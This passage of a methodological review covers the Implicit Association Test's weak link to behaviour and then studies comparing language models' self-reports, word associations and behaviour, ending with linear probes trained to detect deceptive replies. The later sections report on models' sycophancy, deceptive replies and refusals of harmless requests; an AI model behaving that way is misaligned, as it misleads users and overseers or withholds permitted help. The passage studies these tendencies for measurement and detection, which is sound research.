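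The earliest meta-analysis, by Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues in 2009, drew on 122 reports on topics from consumer choices to drug use. For relations between Black and White people, the average correlation with behaviour was .24 for the IAT and .12 for self-reports. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, combined 298 correlations on race and ethnicity, which averaged .14 for the IAT. The average for self-reports was similar, at .12. The largest of the three, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, covered social groups of all kinds. It included 2,240 correlations from 217 reports and 36,071 people, and the average for the IAT was .10.

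### What counted as behaviour

Oswald and colleagues sorted the outcomes into six kinds.

| Outcome | Example | Number of correlations | Average correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of people | Rating the emotion in a face | 138 | .13 |
| Nonverbal and subtle verbal behaviour | Posture during a conversation | 96 | .07 |
| Brain activity | Scans taken during a laboratory task | 26 | .42 |
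| Political preferences | Support for affirmative action | 21 | .13 |
| Conduct toward another person | Choosing a partner for a task | 11 | .14 |
| Response times | Deciding quickly whether to shoot a figure on a screen | 6 | .19 |

Few of the 298 correlations involve discrimination in the ordinary sense. Only 11 involve conduct toward another person, while nearly half involve ratings. Brain activity has the highest average correlation, but that average comes from only 447 people and has a confidence interval from .11 to .73, and Oswald and colleagues do not regard brain scans as behaviour. The response-time tasks resemble the IAT, so their correlation with it may partly reflect a shared method.

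Kurdi and colleagues used 18 categories, including academic performance and criminal sentencing. To keep their estimate conservative, they even retained a study that related racial bias to tobacco use.

### Why the averages differ

Most of the gap between the first two estimates comes from the rules for including results. The 2009 meta-analysis included a correlation if a standard theory predicted it or the original authors had expected it. Oswald and colleagues (2013) included any outcome that "arguably measured some form of discrimination". *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data. The average correlation for Black–White relations rose from .15 to .20, close to the original .24. Fifty-two correlations that the 2009 rules exclude averaged only .03.

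In the supplement to their paper, Oswald and colleagues also listed errors in the 2009 data, such as a study of Germans meeting a Turkish partner that had been filed under Black–White relations. Greenwald and colleagues replied that correcting all of these errors would matter much less than the inclusion rules.

The broad rule includes outcomes that nobody would expect an IAT to predict, while the narrow rule relies on authors' stated expectations, which they sometimes write after seeing the results. Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of .13 in studies that presented the link with behaviour as their main subject and had no moderator, compared with .05 in studies that happened to include both measures. They acknowledged that some authors may have made the link their main subject because it turned out to be significant.

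The two sides also disagree about how to interpret 33 correlations in the 2013 data that concern only how people judged or treated White people, and that average −.02. Greenwald and colleagues count this result in the IAT's favour, as evidence of discriminant validity. But a race IAT measures preference for one group over the other, and Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that discrimination comes more from favouring one's own group than from hostility to others. If she is right, a race IAT given to mostly White participants should predict how well they treat White people, and an average correlation near zero is evidence against the test's validity.

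The correlations also vary widely between studies. Kurdi and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a new study would usually fall between −.14 and .32. It was highest, at .37, in 13 studies that set out to test the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT or a similar task with opposite attributes (such as "good" and "bad"), compared the treatment of two groups, and chose behaviour that closely matched the test. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked most of these features after finding that they went with higher correlations in the same data. The evidence for close matching is especially doubtful, because matching predicted higher correlations when the coders knew the studies' results, but not reliably when a coder did not.

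Small samples make individual studies hard to interpret. The median sample was 40 people, whereas a study needs 782 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .10.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that all the meta-analyses show IAT scores are poor predictors of behaviour. Even a correlation of .24 accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance. Greenwald and colleagues replied that small effects matter when they apply to many people, or to the same person many times.

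Kurdi and colleagues illustrated that argument with hiring. They supposed that an equally qualified man and woman applied for each of 5.7 million jobs, and calculated that with a correlation of .10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions, men would get 3.36 million of the jobs and women 2.34 million. This does not follow, because the correlation measures whether more biased managers hire differently from less biased ones, not whether managers favour men on average. With a correlation of .10, the more biased half of managers could hire the man 55 per cent of the time and the less biased half 45 per cent, and men and women would get equal numbers of jobs. If every manager favoured men to the same degree, men would get most of the jobs and the correlation would be zero.

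### Four indirect tasks and 250 outcomes

The meta-analyses mainly compare the IAT with self-reports. To compare indirect tasks with each other, researchers need to use them to predict the same outcomes. Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) did this in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, with 120,882 volunteers on the Project Implicit website. In each session, the computer assigned one of ten topics, such as race, age or weight, and one of four tasks. The volunteers also answered 25 questions on the topic, covering their support for policies, contact with the group, beliefs about it and likely reactions to its members.

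The single-category IAT in this study showed only the stigmatised group, such as old people. The last column of the table gives each average correlation corrected for the task's retest reliability.

| Task | Outcomes reliably predicted | Average correlation with outcomes | Retest correlation | Average corrected for the task's unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category IAT | 76% | .098 | .39 | .16 |
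| IAT | 60% | .079 | .35 | .13 |
| Sorting paired features | 50% | .062 | .34 | .11 |
| Evaluative priming | 24% | .028 | .13 | .08 |

Of the indirect tasks, the single-category IAT predicted the outcomes best. Even after accounting for self-reported attitudes, it predicted 64 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary IAT. But it agreed less well with the other indirect tasks than the ordinary IAT did, and its correlation with priming was zero.

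Axt and colleagues attribute the result to the content of the outcomes, about 78 per cent of which mentioned only the stigmatised group, such as whether companies may set a retirement age for older employees. Reactions to young people affect an ordinary IAT score but would be mostly irrelevant to such outcomes. Among the 28 outcomes that mentioned both groups, the single-category IAT and the ordinary IAT each improved prediction beyond self-reports for 8. The researchers also rescored the ordinary IAT using only the trials that showed the stigmatised group. This version reliably predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes, but its average correlation was .062, lower than the full test's .079, so it gives the explanation mixed support.

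The topic again mattered more than the task. The ordinary IAT's average correlation with the outcomes ranged from .01 for gender and science to .21 for sexuality.

All 250 outcomes were self-reports, so the study cannot show which task best predicts what people do. Relying on self-reports might have favoured whichever task was most like a questionnaire. That probably doesn't explain why the single-category IAT did best, because it correlated less with self-reported attitudes (.14) than the ordinary IAT did (.20). But a task that predicts spontaneous behaviour could still have done badly on these outcomes.

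### Behaviour as another measure

Researchers who use behaviour to choose among tests assume that the behaviour measures prejudice better than the tests do. A single act is usually a poor measure, because it also depends on mood, misunderstanding and who else is present. Suppose that an attitude and a general tendency to discriminate correlate at .40, that the IAT has a reliability of .50 and that one observed act has a reliability of .20 (an invented figure). The attenuation formula gives an expected correlation of .40 × √(.50 × .20), or .13, which is about what the meta-analyses found. If researchers averaged ten such acts per person, the reliability of the behaviour would rise to .71 and the expected correlation to .24.

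There is some evidence that averaging strengthens the correlation between indirect measures and behaviour. Kurdi and colleagues note that correlations tend to be relatively large in studies of doctors and patients, which combine behaviour across many people. Average IAT scores for whole regions also correlate more strongly with outcomes such as police use of lethal force. But these are correlations across regions, and a region's average score could reflect local conditions even if no individual's score predicted that person's behaviour.

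Measures of behaviour also have method variance. Someone who gives little money to a Black student group may be prejudiced, or may give little to anyone. Subtracting that gift from the person's gift to a White student group removes the effect of general generosity. Consistent with this, Kurdi and colleagues found that the IAT correlated more strongly on average with difference scores (.13) than with behaviour toward the stigmatised group alone (.09). But as with response times, the subtraction probably makes the measure somewhat less reliable.

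Many psychologists expected self-reports to predict deliberate behaviour, such as choosing whom to hire, and indirect measures to predict behaviour that people control less, such as posture and eye contact. The evidence supports the prediction about self-reports fairly well. In the data from Kurdi and colleagues, the expected correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose from .01 for the least controllable behaviour to .16 for the most controllable. The IAT's correlation with behaviour did not depend on controllability. Oswald and colleagues found that the IAT's average correlation with nonverbal and subtle verbal behaviour, which it was supposed to predict well, was only .07 and not reliably different from zero. These results weaken one of the main reasons for thinking that the IAT and questionnaires disagree because they measure different kinds of attitude.

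If behaviour is to be the standard for judging indirect measures, different behavioural measures of prejudice should agree with one another. The meta-analyses include only correlations between tests and behaviours, so they do not show whether this is the case. Kurdi and colleagues complained that researchers choose outcomes ad hoc, and that psychologists have put far more effort into validating the tests than the behaviours. If two behaviours each correlated with the IAT at the average of .14, and shared nothing except what a single IAT score captures, they would correlate with each other at .02 (.14 × .14). Any stronger agreement would have to come from something else, such as prejudice that the IAT misses or similarities between the situations.

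Self-reports correlated at .45 with judgements about groups and at −.06 with neurological and physiological responses. These outcomes can hardly be interchangeable measures of one tendency to discriminate, although the first correlation may be higher partly because self-reports and judgements are measured in similar ways.

### Refusing by letter and refusing in person

The best-known conflict between an attitude measure and behaviour predates indirect measures. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported visiting about 250 hotels and restaurants around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Only one turned them away. He later wrote to the establishments asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, and over 90% of the 128 that replied said no. Psychologists long cited the study as evidence that attitudes do not predict behaviour.

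Donald Campbell, co-author of the multitrait-multimethod paper, disputed this reading in 1963, arguing that the two refusals differ in difficulty. Writing "no" to a stranger's letter takes almost no effort, while turning away a polite couple at the desk risks an argument in front of other guests. A moderately prejudiced owner would refuse by letter but not in person, so a single attitude can produce both responses. The owner would be inconsistent only if he turned the couple away in person and then wrote that Chinese guests were welcome.

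The argument also shows why a correlation between two acts can mislead. If 60 per cent of owners refused by letter, 5 per cent refused in person, and everyone who refused in person also refused by letter, the owners would be perfectly consistent in Campbell's sense. Yet the correlation between the two acts would be only √[(.05 × .40) / (.95 × .60)], or .19. With proportions like LaPiere's, it could not exceed about .02.

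LaPiere's data are compatible with Campbell's explanation but barely test it, because one refusal in person is too few to show whether the most prejudiced owners are the ones who refuse in person. The data also fit other explanations. The clerk who admitted the couple may not have been the person who answered the letter. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the clerk saw a particular couple travelling with a White American. According to Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's principle of compatibility, a measure predicts behaviour best when both concern the same action, target, context and time. Oswald and colleagues found little sign that researchers had followed this principle when choosing self-report measures for IAT studies.

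Thresholds explain why some acts are more common than others much better than they explain why acts correlate weakly with a graded score. If attitudes follow a bell curve and only the most prejudiced 5 per cent of people perform an act, a perfect measure of the attitude would still correlate with the act at only .47. If half of people perform the act, the correlation would be .80. The rarity of discrimination can therefore account for part of the gap between a strong relationship and an observed correlation of .10, but measurement error or a real difference must account for the rest. Thresholds also don't explain why an IAT and a priming task rank people differently, since one attitude with two thresholds would leave people in the same order.

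### One scale for words and deeds

Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel, in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, turned Campbell's idea into a statistical model. They infer a person's attitude from how many increasingly difficult things the person says and does. Someone who cares about the environment might acknowledge that people cause climate change, regularly recycle cardboard and, at greater cost, give up meat. The model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, sets the probability of each response from two quantities:

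log [P / (1 − P)] = attitude − difficulty

P is the probability that the person performs the act or agrees with the statement. For example, if a hotel owner has a prejudice of 1, and refusal has a difficulty of −1 by letter and 5 in person, the owner refuses with a probability of .88 by letter and .02 in person.

When two people face the same act, its difficulty cancels out, so the difference between their log odds equals the difference between their attitudes, whichever act the researcher chooses. Kaiser and colleagues call this "specific objectivity" and compare it to temperature. The difference between a warm room and a person's body is about 1.8 times the difference between a cold night and a beaker of ice, in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the same way, comparisons between people should not depend on which questions or acts make up the test.

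Kaiser and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 787 residents of Saxony-Anhalt in Germany. Fifty items asked what people had done for the environment, and 48 asked for opinions, intentions and similar views about such acts. After correction for unreliability, a scale made only from the reported acts correlated at .83 with one made only from the views. Two other scales, which mixed acts and views but shared no items, correlated at .94. The researchers concluded that all the scales measure one attribute.

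The .94 correlation between the mixed scales is weak support for that conclusion. Each scale contained 25 reported acts and 24 statements, so both measured the same mix and would correlate highly even if acts and statements reflected separate attributes. The .83 correlation between acts and statements is the relevant figure, and it leaves about 31 per cent of the variance unshared. It may also overstate how closely people's statements match their behaviour, because the acts were self-reported in the same questionnaire, and anyone who exaggerated their concern for the environment could have exaggerated both. Bar-Anan and Vianello, by contrast, took an even higher correlation, between implicit and explicit factors for politics, as evidence of two attitudes.

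A gap between what people say and what they do cannot refute the theory, because the less common response can always be described as more difficult. Reversals, in which people do the harder thing but not the easier one, can count against it. The Rasch model allows some reversals but predicts how many, and a clear excess would mean that something besides one attitude and the difficulty of the acts affects the responses. The order of difficulty should also be the same for different groups of people. If some hotel owners found it easier to refuse in person and others found it easier to refuse by letter, a single scale would not fit them all.

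The most demanding test would use behaviour that researchers observe directly, with enough acts per person for a reliable score. If the same attitude underlies what people say and what they do, that score should rank them in nearly the same order as their statements do, after correction for random error.

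## What language models say, associate and do

Few studies of people observe enough behaviour to give each person a reliable score. Reliable scores are much easier to get from a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, because researchers can collect thousands of responses, each in a new conversation. They can also give the model questionnaires and association tests adapted from human versions. The resulting scores can contain much less random error than most human scores, but different kinds of measure still often give conflicting results.

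### Carrying the methods over

Questionnaires need the least change for use with language models. The model reads a statement about its habits and replies with a number from 1 to 5. Association tests for models do not use response times. In one kind, the model assigns each word in a list to one of two names, and the score depends on which words go with which name. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) imitates priming instead. It links a model's word associations into a network and simulates how activation spreads from one word to others. To measure behaviour, researchers give the model a task and score what it writes or chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, models had to carry out the tasks they chose, because a choice without consequences is closer to a stated preference.

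Many of these studies measure tendencies such as caution or flattery, which are not strictly attitudes. "Self-report" here means only that researchers prompted the model to describe itself, and a score does not imply that the model has feelings or beliefs.

Researchers then calculate the same correlations as before, but each data point is usually a model instead of a person. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's criteria to test whether benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) that supposedly measure the same concept rank models similarly. The samples are small. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .25 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.16 to .59, and with eight models the interval runs from −.55 to .81. These intervals are too narrow because models from the same developer often share training data and methods, and so are not independent.

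Models may also differ too little for a test to rank them well. The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* all had similar preferences among questions and tasks. A strong average tendency may leave few differences to measure, as with self-esteem in people.

Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same questionnaire 30 times without remembering its earlier answers, as long as each run is a new conversation. Averaging many runs removes most of the random error, so noise is a less likely explanation for a low correlation between measures.

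### Self-descriptions and rated behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported that models answer personality questionnaires coherently, but that their answers do not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. The result was ambiguous because the questionnaires measured human traits, such as extraversion, which may not describe how models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addressed this with 300 new items about model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 rating-scale items produced five factors.

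To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts that invited the behaviours without requiring them, and collected five responses to each prompt from every model, or 2,500 in all. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | A high scorer | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | The same, corrected for unreliability | Self-report and judges | Human ratings and judges |
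|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .71 | .20 | .53 |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .26 | .53 | .59 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .14 | −.11 | .55 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgement | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | −.18 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | −.18 | −.11 | .63 |

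Each correlation between self-report and human ratings has too wide an interval to be informative alone. Their average is .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18, which rules out moderate agreement overall. Noise in the self-reports cannot explain the low average, because the five scales had internal consistencies of .93 or higher. The human scores were less reliable (.31 to .62), but their maximum possible correlation with a perfect measure was still .55 to .78.

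Guardedness is the clearest case of models' self-reports not reflecting differences between them. Human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other factor, and people and judges agreed about it most, so models evidently differ in how cautious they are. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

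Verbosity may be an exception, but if all five true correlations were zero, a study of this size would still find at least one as far from zero as .40 about a fifth of the time. The correlation for verbosity was also positive on average when Contreras analysed each of the 20 prompts separately, which gives some further support. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model produced, so it may reflect a habit of adding unrequested material more than length.

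For responsiveness, a researcher who checked the questionnaire only against language-model judges would have concluded that it worked well. Self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The judges' ratings correlated at .59 with people's, so if all three scores reflected a single quality plus unrelated influences, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. With only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance, but the self-reports and the judges' ratings may also share method variance, since language models produced both. Controlling for response length and formatting did not remove the agreement between them.

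Contreras concludes that self-report and open-ended behaviour are largely decoupled in current models, and suggests that training has taught models to describe themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. But two kinds of self-report in the study disagreed as much as self-report and behaviour did. Sixty of the 300 items described a situation and asked the model to choose among four responses, and scores on these items had an average correlation of −.07 with scores on rating-scale items for the same tendency. In people, giving a direct and an indirect test the same structure greatly improved their agreement. Contreras acknowledges that some of the gap between self-report and behaviour in models may likewise come from the rating-scale format.

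### One conversation or two

Broad questionnaires predict specific acts poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore used items about attitudes and intentions toward a particular act in a particular context, based on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. Before a card game, for example, they asked the model how carefully it intended to turn over cards, not whether it was cautious in general. Other tasks measured sycophancy, honesty (how a model stated and revised its confidence in an answer) and bias on an adapted IAT.

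The researchers ran each of 11 models under about 54 settings, which combined different system prompts (standing instructions), random seeds, levels of randomness and versions of the questionnaire. They then correlated self-report with behaviour across the settings for each model, not across models. A positive correlation means that a model did more of something in the settings where it expressed more support for doing it. Every model could show this pattern even if self-reports ranked the models wrongly, so the results do not contradict those of Contreras.

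In half of the tests, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. In the other half, the task began a new conversation with the same settings. The last two columns of the table show how well each score correlated between the two arrangements.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
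|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk in the card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Bias on the adapted IAT | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Giving a model a questionnaire and then a task in the same conversation creates method variance, because the model generates its replies in the task from all the earlier text, including the questionnaire and its own answers. If one version of the questionnaire describes taking risks and another describes avoiding losses, each may push both the answers and the later behaviour toward what it describes. The two scores then rise and fall together across versions, even if the model has no lasting tendency of its own.

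A similar problem arose in the Texas study of self-esteem, where indirect tasks correlated with questionnaires only among students who had filled in the questionnaires first. The researchers could not erase the questions from those students' memories, but starting a new conversation with a model removes the questionnaire completely.

For sycophancy, this eliminated the correlation. The models' self-reports stayed fairly consistent, but their behaviour in a new conversation was unrelated to their behaviour after the questionnaire. In Qwen 235B, the two measures of behaviour correlated at −.96, an almost complete reversal. The correlation of .47 therefore mostly reflected the questionnaire's effect on the models' subsequent behaviour.

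Most of the link for honesty remained, but Kocielnik and colleagues treat it as provisional because the two versions of the honesty questionnaire were not opposites, which ruled out one of their checks. The card-game correlations were weak in both arrangements. With all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

The strong negative correlation for bias also remained. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative correlation, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. The researchers scored behaviour by how well it matched the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model always sorts words in the same stereotyped way and always endorses an unbiased policy over a biased one. Its behaviour scores low when the policy is unbiased, which the model endorses,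 and high when the policy is biased, which it rejects. The correlation is then negative even though the behaviour never changes. Behaviour on this task was almost perfectly consistent (.98), which fits this explanation. But the scoring may not explain everything, because the correlation also remained in an analysis of differences between the two versions.

The average correlation in a shared conversation, excluding the bias task, was .40, within the range of .25 to .50 that the researchers cite for intentions and behaviour in people. This comparison overstates how similar the models are to people, because the human figures describe differences between people, while the .40 average describes one model under different settings. Some of those settings also changed the text that came before the behaviour.

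Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models personas, using 30 character descriptions. The models' self-reports became more consistent between conversations in most cases, but they did not become a much better guide to behaviour. When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, the correlation between them rose only to .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty.

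Behavioural tests also have method variance. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each sycophancy benchmark uses its own fixed script, which sets how often the user objects and whether the user names another answer. It also cites evidence that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changes measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. If some models shift by 5 points and others by 20, two behavioural tests of the same tendency could rank them differently.

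### From word vectors to word lists

Association tests for language models began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test applies the logic of the IAT by measuring, for example, whether men's names are closer to career words than women's names are. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared such scores with bias in practical tasks, which researchers had hoped the scores would predict, and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings.

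Later work showed that the correlation between bias measures depends partly on the materials used. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal bias score that had correlated strongly with bias in a task, and found a strong correlation only when both were calculated from the same data set. When the data sets differed, the two measures shared 2.5 per cent of their variance. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison using words taken from the practical tasks themselves. Correlations were moderate to high for working out which person a pronoun refers to, but there was little or no correlation for detecting hate speech, even with matched words. This may be because resolving a pronoun depends more directly on associations between words, such as "she" and "nurse", than recognising hate speech does.

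Embeddings are often unavailable for commercial models, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, developed a test that needs only a prompt. The model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, some to do with weddings and some with offices. It writes one of the names after each word. The score is

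bias = (wedding words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

Suppose there are seven wedding words and seven office words. If Julia gets six wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or .58. A score of 1 is completely stereotyped, 0 is neutral and −1 is the reverse of the stereotype.

Eight models showed stereotyped associations on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes, including some about race, gender, religion and age. One of them, GPT-4, had shown little or no bias on standard tests. When a question about a social group lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 said so 98 per cent of the time. But when it had to assign pleasant and unpleasant words to "black" or "white", in one reply it gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white".

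### When associations predict decisions

Bai and colleagues also designed a decision test for each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then assigns one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. For GPT-4, a one-unit increase in the association score, such as from neutral to completely stereotyped, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, 73 per cent of decisions would be discriminatory at a score of 1.

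The two tests were very similar, however. Both asked the model to divide stereotyped items between two people and gave it no better reason for choosing. GPT-4 was less biased when it answered yes or no about one candidate at a time. To pair the scores, the researchers also put both tests in a single prompt, so GPT-4 made the decision just after assigning the words. The study of separate conversations suggests that using a single prompt could produce much of the link between the scores, and these data cannot show how much would remain if the tests were separated. The data also come from different prompts to one model, so they do not show that models with stronger associations make more biased decisions.

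*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) examined that question with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class. Eight models each divided 100 points among possible universities or types of school, given only a surname. In a separate task, the models scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applications contained relevant evidence and were identical except for the name.

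All eight models gave upper-class surnames more high-status points than common surnames. The difference ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, which could have been chance, to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But the surnames had almost no effect on decisions. In five models, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of the other three showed a large advantage for upper-class names. Across models, the strength of the association and the effect on decisions correlated at .20, with an interval from about −.59 to .79.

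That correlation is weak evidence about whether the measures converge, because the decision effects varied little beyond chance. The effects are also in raw points, which the models used very differently. When the effects are expressed in standard deviations, the published figures give a correlation of about −.19. The averages are much more informative. They show that models can readily link a surname to social class and still ignore it when they have relevant evidence, so a strong association is a poor basis for predicting discrimination in tasks like these. The models might use the surname more in a task with less evidence.

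### When associations match ratings

Language models' results on association tests can agree well with their answers to direct questions. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) studied Straattaal ("street language"), an urban youth dialect with many words from migrants' languages. Seven models assigned Straattaal and standard Dutch words to two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not. They also rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they linked each variety with a migration background. The two scores correlated at .58, or .67 when the association test named the language varieties and social groups. Among 83 people, an IAT and the same ratings correlated at only .19.

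The three studies compared associations with quite different things.

| Study | What researchers compared with associations | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Decisions about the same stereotype, in the same prompt | Prompts to GPT-4 | Odds of a biased decision 2.68 times as high per unit |
| Abdullah X | Scores for applicants who differed only in name | Eight models | r = .20 |
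| Oldenhof and colleagues | Ratings of the same association | Seven models, each under three instructions | Rank correlations of .58 and .67 |

Both tasks in the Dutch study were about who speaks Straattaal, one using word lists and the other a scale. When the word test named the groups, the tasks were more alike and the correlation was higher. The outcome was also another measure of the association, whereas the Chilean study measured whether models used an association in a decision where it was irrelevant.

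The models in the Dutch study also differed widely on both measures. Qwen3-30B had an average association score of .05 and rated standard Dutch as slightly more linked to migration than Straattaal. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored .87, and its ratings of the two varieties differed by 50 points in the expected direction. Some of this range may reflect how well each model had learned the dialect. A model that doesn't recognise the words will score near zero on both tasks, whatever it associates with the people who use them. Differences in dialect knowledge could therefore raise the correlation between the two measures across models, just as response speed once raised correlations between IATs.

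The correlations of .58 and .67 come from 21 data points, because each of the seven models answered once as a speaker of Straattaal, once as a non-speaker and once without either instruction. The instructions changed both scores, so they might have created some of the agreement. But the models also rank similarly on the two scores when the published means are averaged over the three conditions, with a rank correlation of about .82.

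Oldenhof and colleagues also gave the word test to 40 people, with six words from each variety. In 100 of 160 attempts, participants assigned every Straattaal word to the name suggesting a migration background and every standard word to the other name. They had apparently noticed the categories and deliberately applied a rule rather than responding automatically. The researchers concluded that in people, this test works mainly as an indirectly worded self-report. If the same is true in models, the test's correlation with ratings is more like agreement between two questionnaires than between an IAT and a questionnaire.

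Direct questions and word tests can still give very different results on more sensitive topics. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. If every model gives the same neutral answer to the direct question, those answers cannot correlate with the word test results. The Dutch study may have found higher agreement partly because its models were willing to say who speaks Straattaal.

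### Sorting by a rule

Unlike the human IAT, word-assignment tests have no correct answers. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) kept the IAT's sorting rule. For each word, the model chose between two pairs of categories, such as "male and career" and "female and family", and was correct if the pair included the word's category. In other trials, "male" was paired with "family" and "female" with "career". The score is the drop in accuracy when the pairings go against the stereotype. Cohen and Kincaid analysed refusals and unusable replies separately so that they would not be mistaken for bias.

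On counter-stereotypical pairings of gender and career, accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, whose drop is indistinguishable from zero. On pairings of gender with science and the arts, the drops were 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points respectively.

These results differ from those of the word-assignment tests, where larger and newer models often had the strongest associations, possibly because a capable model can follow the sorting rule almost perfectly whatever the pairing, while a word-assignment test has no correct answer to steer it away from the stereotype. If so, greater capability would lower scores on the sorting test and raise them on the word-assignment test, and the two could rank the same models in opposite orders. The studies tested different models, mostly on different topics, so their results can't show whether this explanation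 is right. A direct comparison would give both tests to the same models on several topics, in separate conversations, along with a task that measures how well each model follows sorting rules without stereotypes.

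## Internal probes compared with each other and with self-reports

Questionnaires, association tests and behavioural tasks all score what a language model writes. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that turns activations into a score for some property, such as whether a reply is deceptive. Probes need no rating scale and no question that might give away the purpose of the test, but they still have method variance, much of it from the examples researchers use to train them.

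### How a probe is trained and scored

At each layer of a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) has a list of activations, 8,192 of them in Llama 3.3 70B. A linear probe multiplies each activation, h, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + constant

To find the weights, researchers collect activations from two labelled sets of examples and choose weights that give one set high scores and the other low ones, often using logistic regression. A simpler method uses the difference between the two sets' average activations as the weights.

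Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. After each instruction, the researchers inserted the same reply, such as a statement about blue whales, and recorded the activations. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. They labelled each example by the instruction that preceded the reply. The training data contained no lies that the model produced itself, and the researchers hoped that weights that distinguish the two instructions would also detect deception elsewhere.

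They then score the probe on new replies, usually with the AUROC, which is the share of deceptive–honest pairs of replies in which the deceptive one scores higher. For example, if three deceptive replies score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two honest ones score 0.9 and −0.5, the deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is .83. Guessing gives .50, and a probe that ranks every pair wrongly gets 0. These comparisons are between texts processed by one model, not between people or models, so a correlation between two probes shows whether they rank the same texts similarly.

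A probe can learn the wrong property even when every label is correct. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. A probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another correctly classified only 7 per cent of "smaller than" statements in Llama 2 13B and 55 per cent in the 70B version. A classifier given only the wording, without activations, got all of them wrong. The probe and the classifier had presumably learned something like "the bigger number comes first", which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. Probes trained on both kinds of statement were 97 per cent accurate on an unrelated topic, translations from Spanish.

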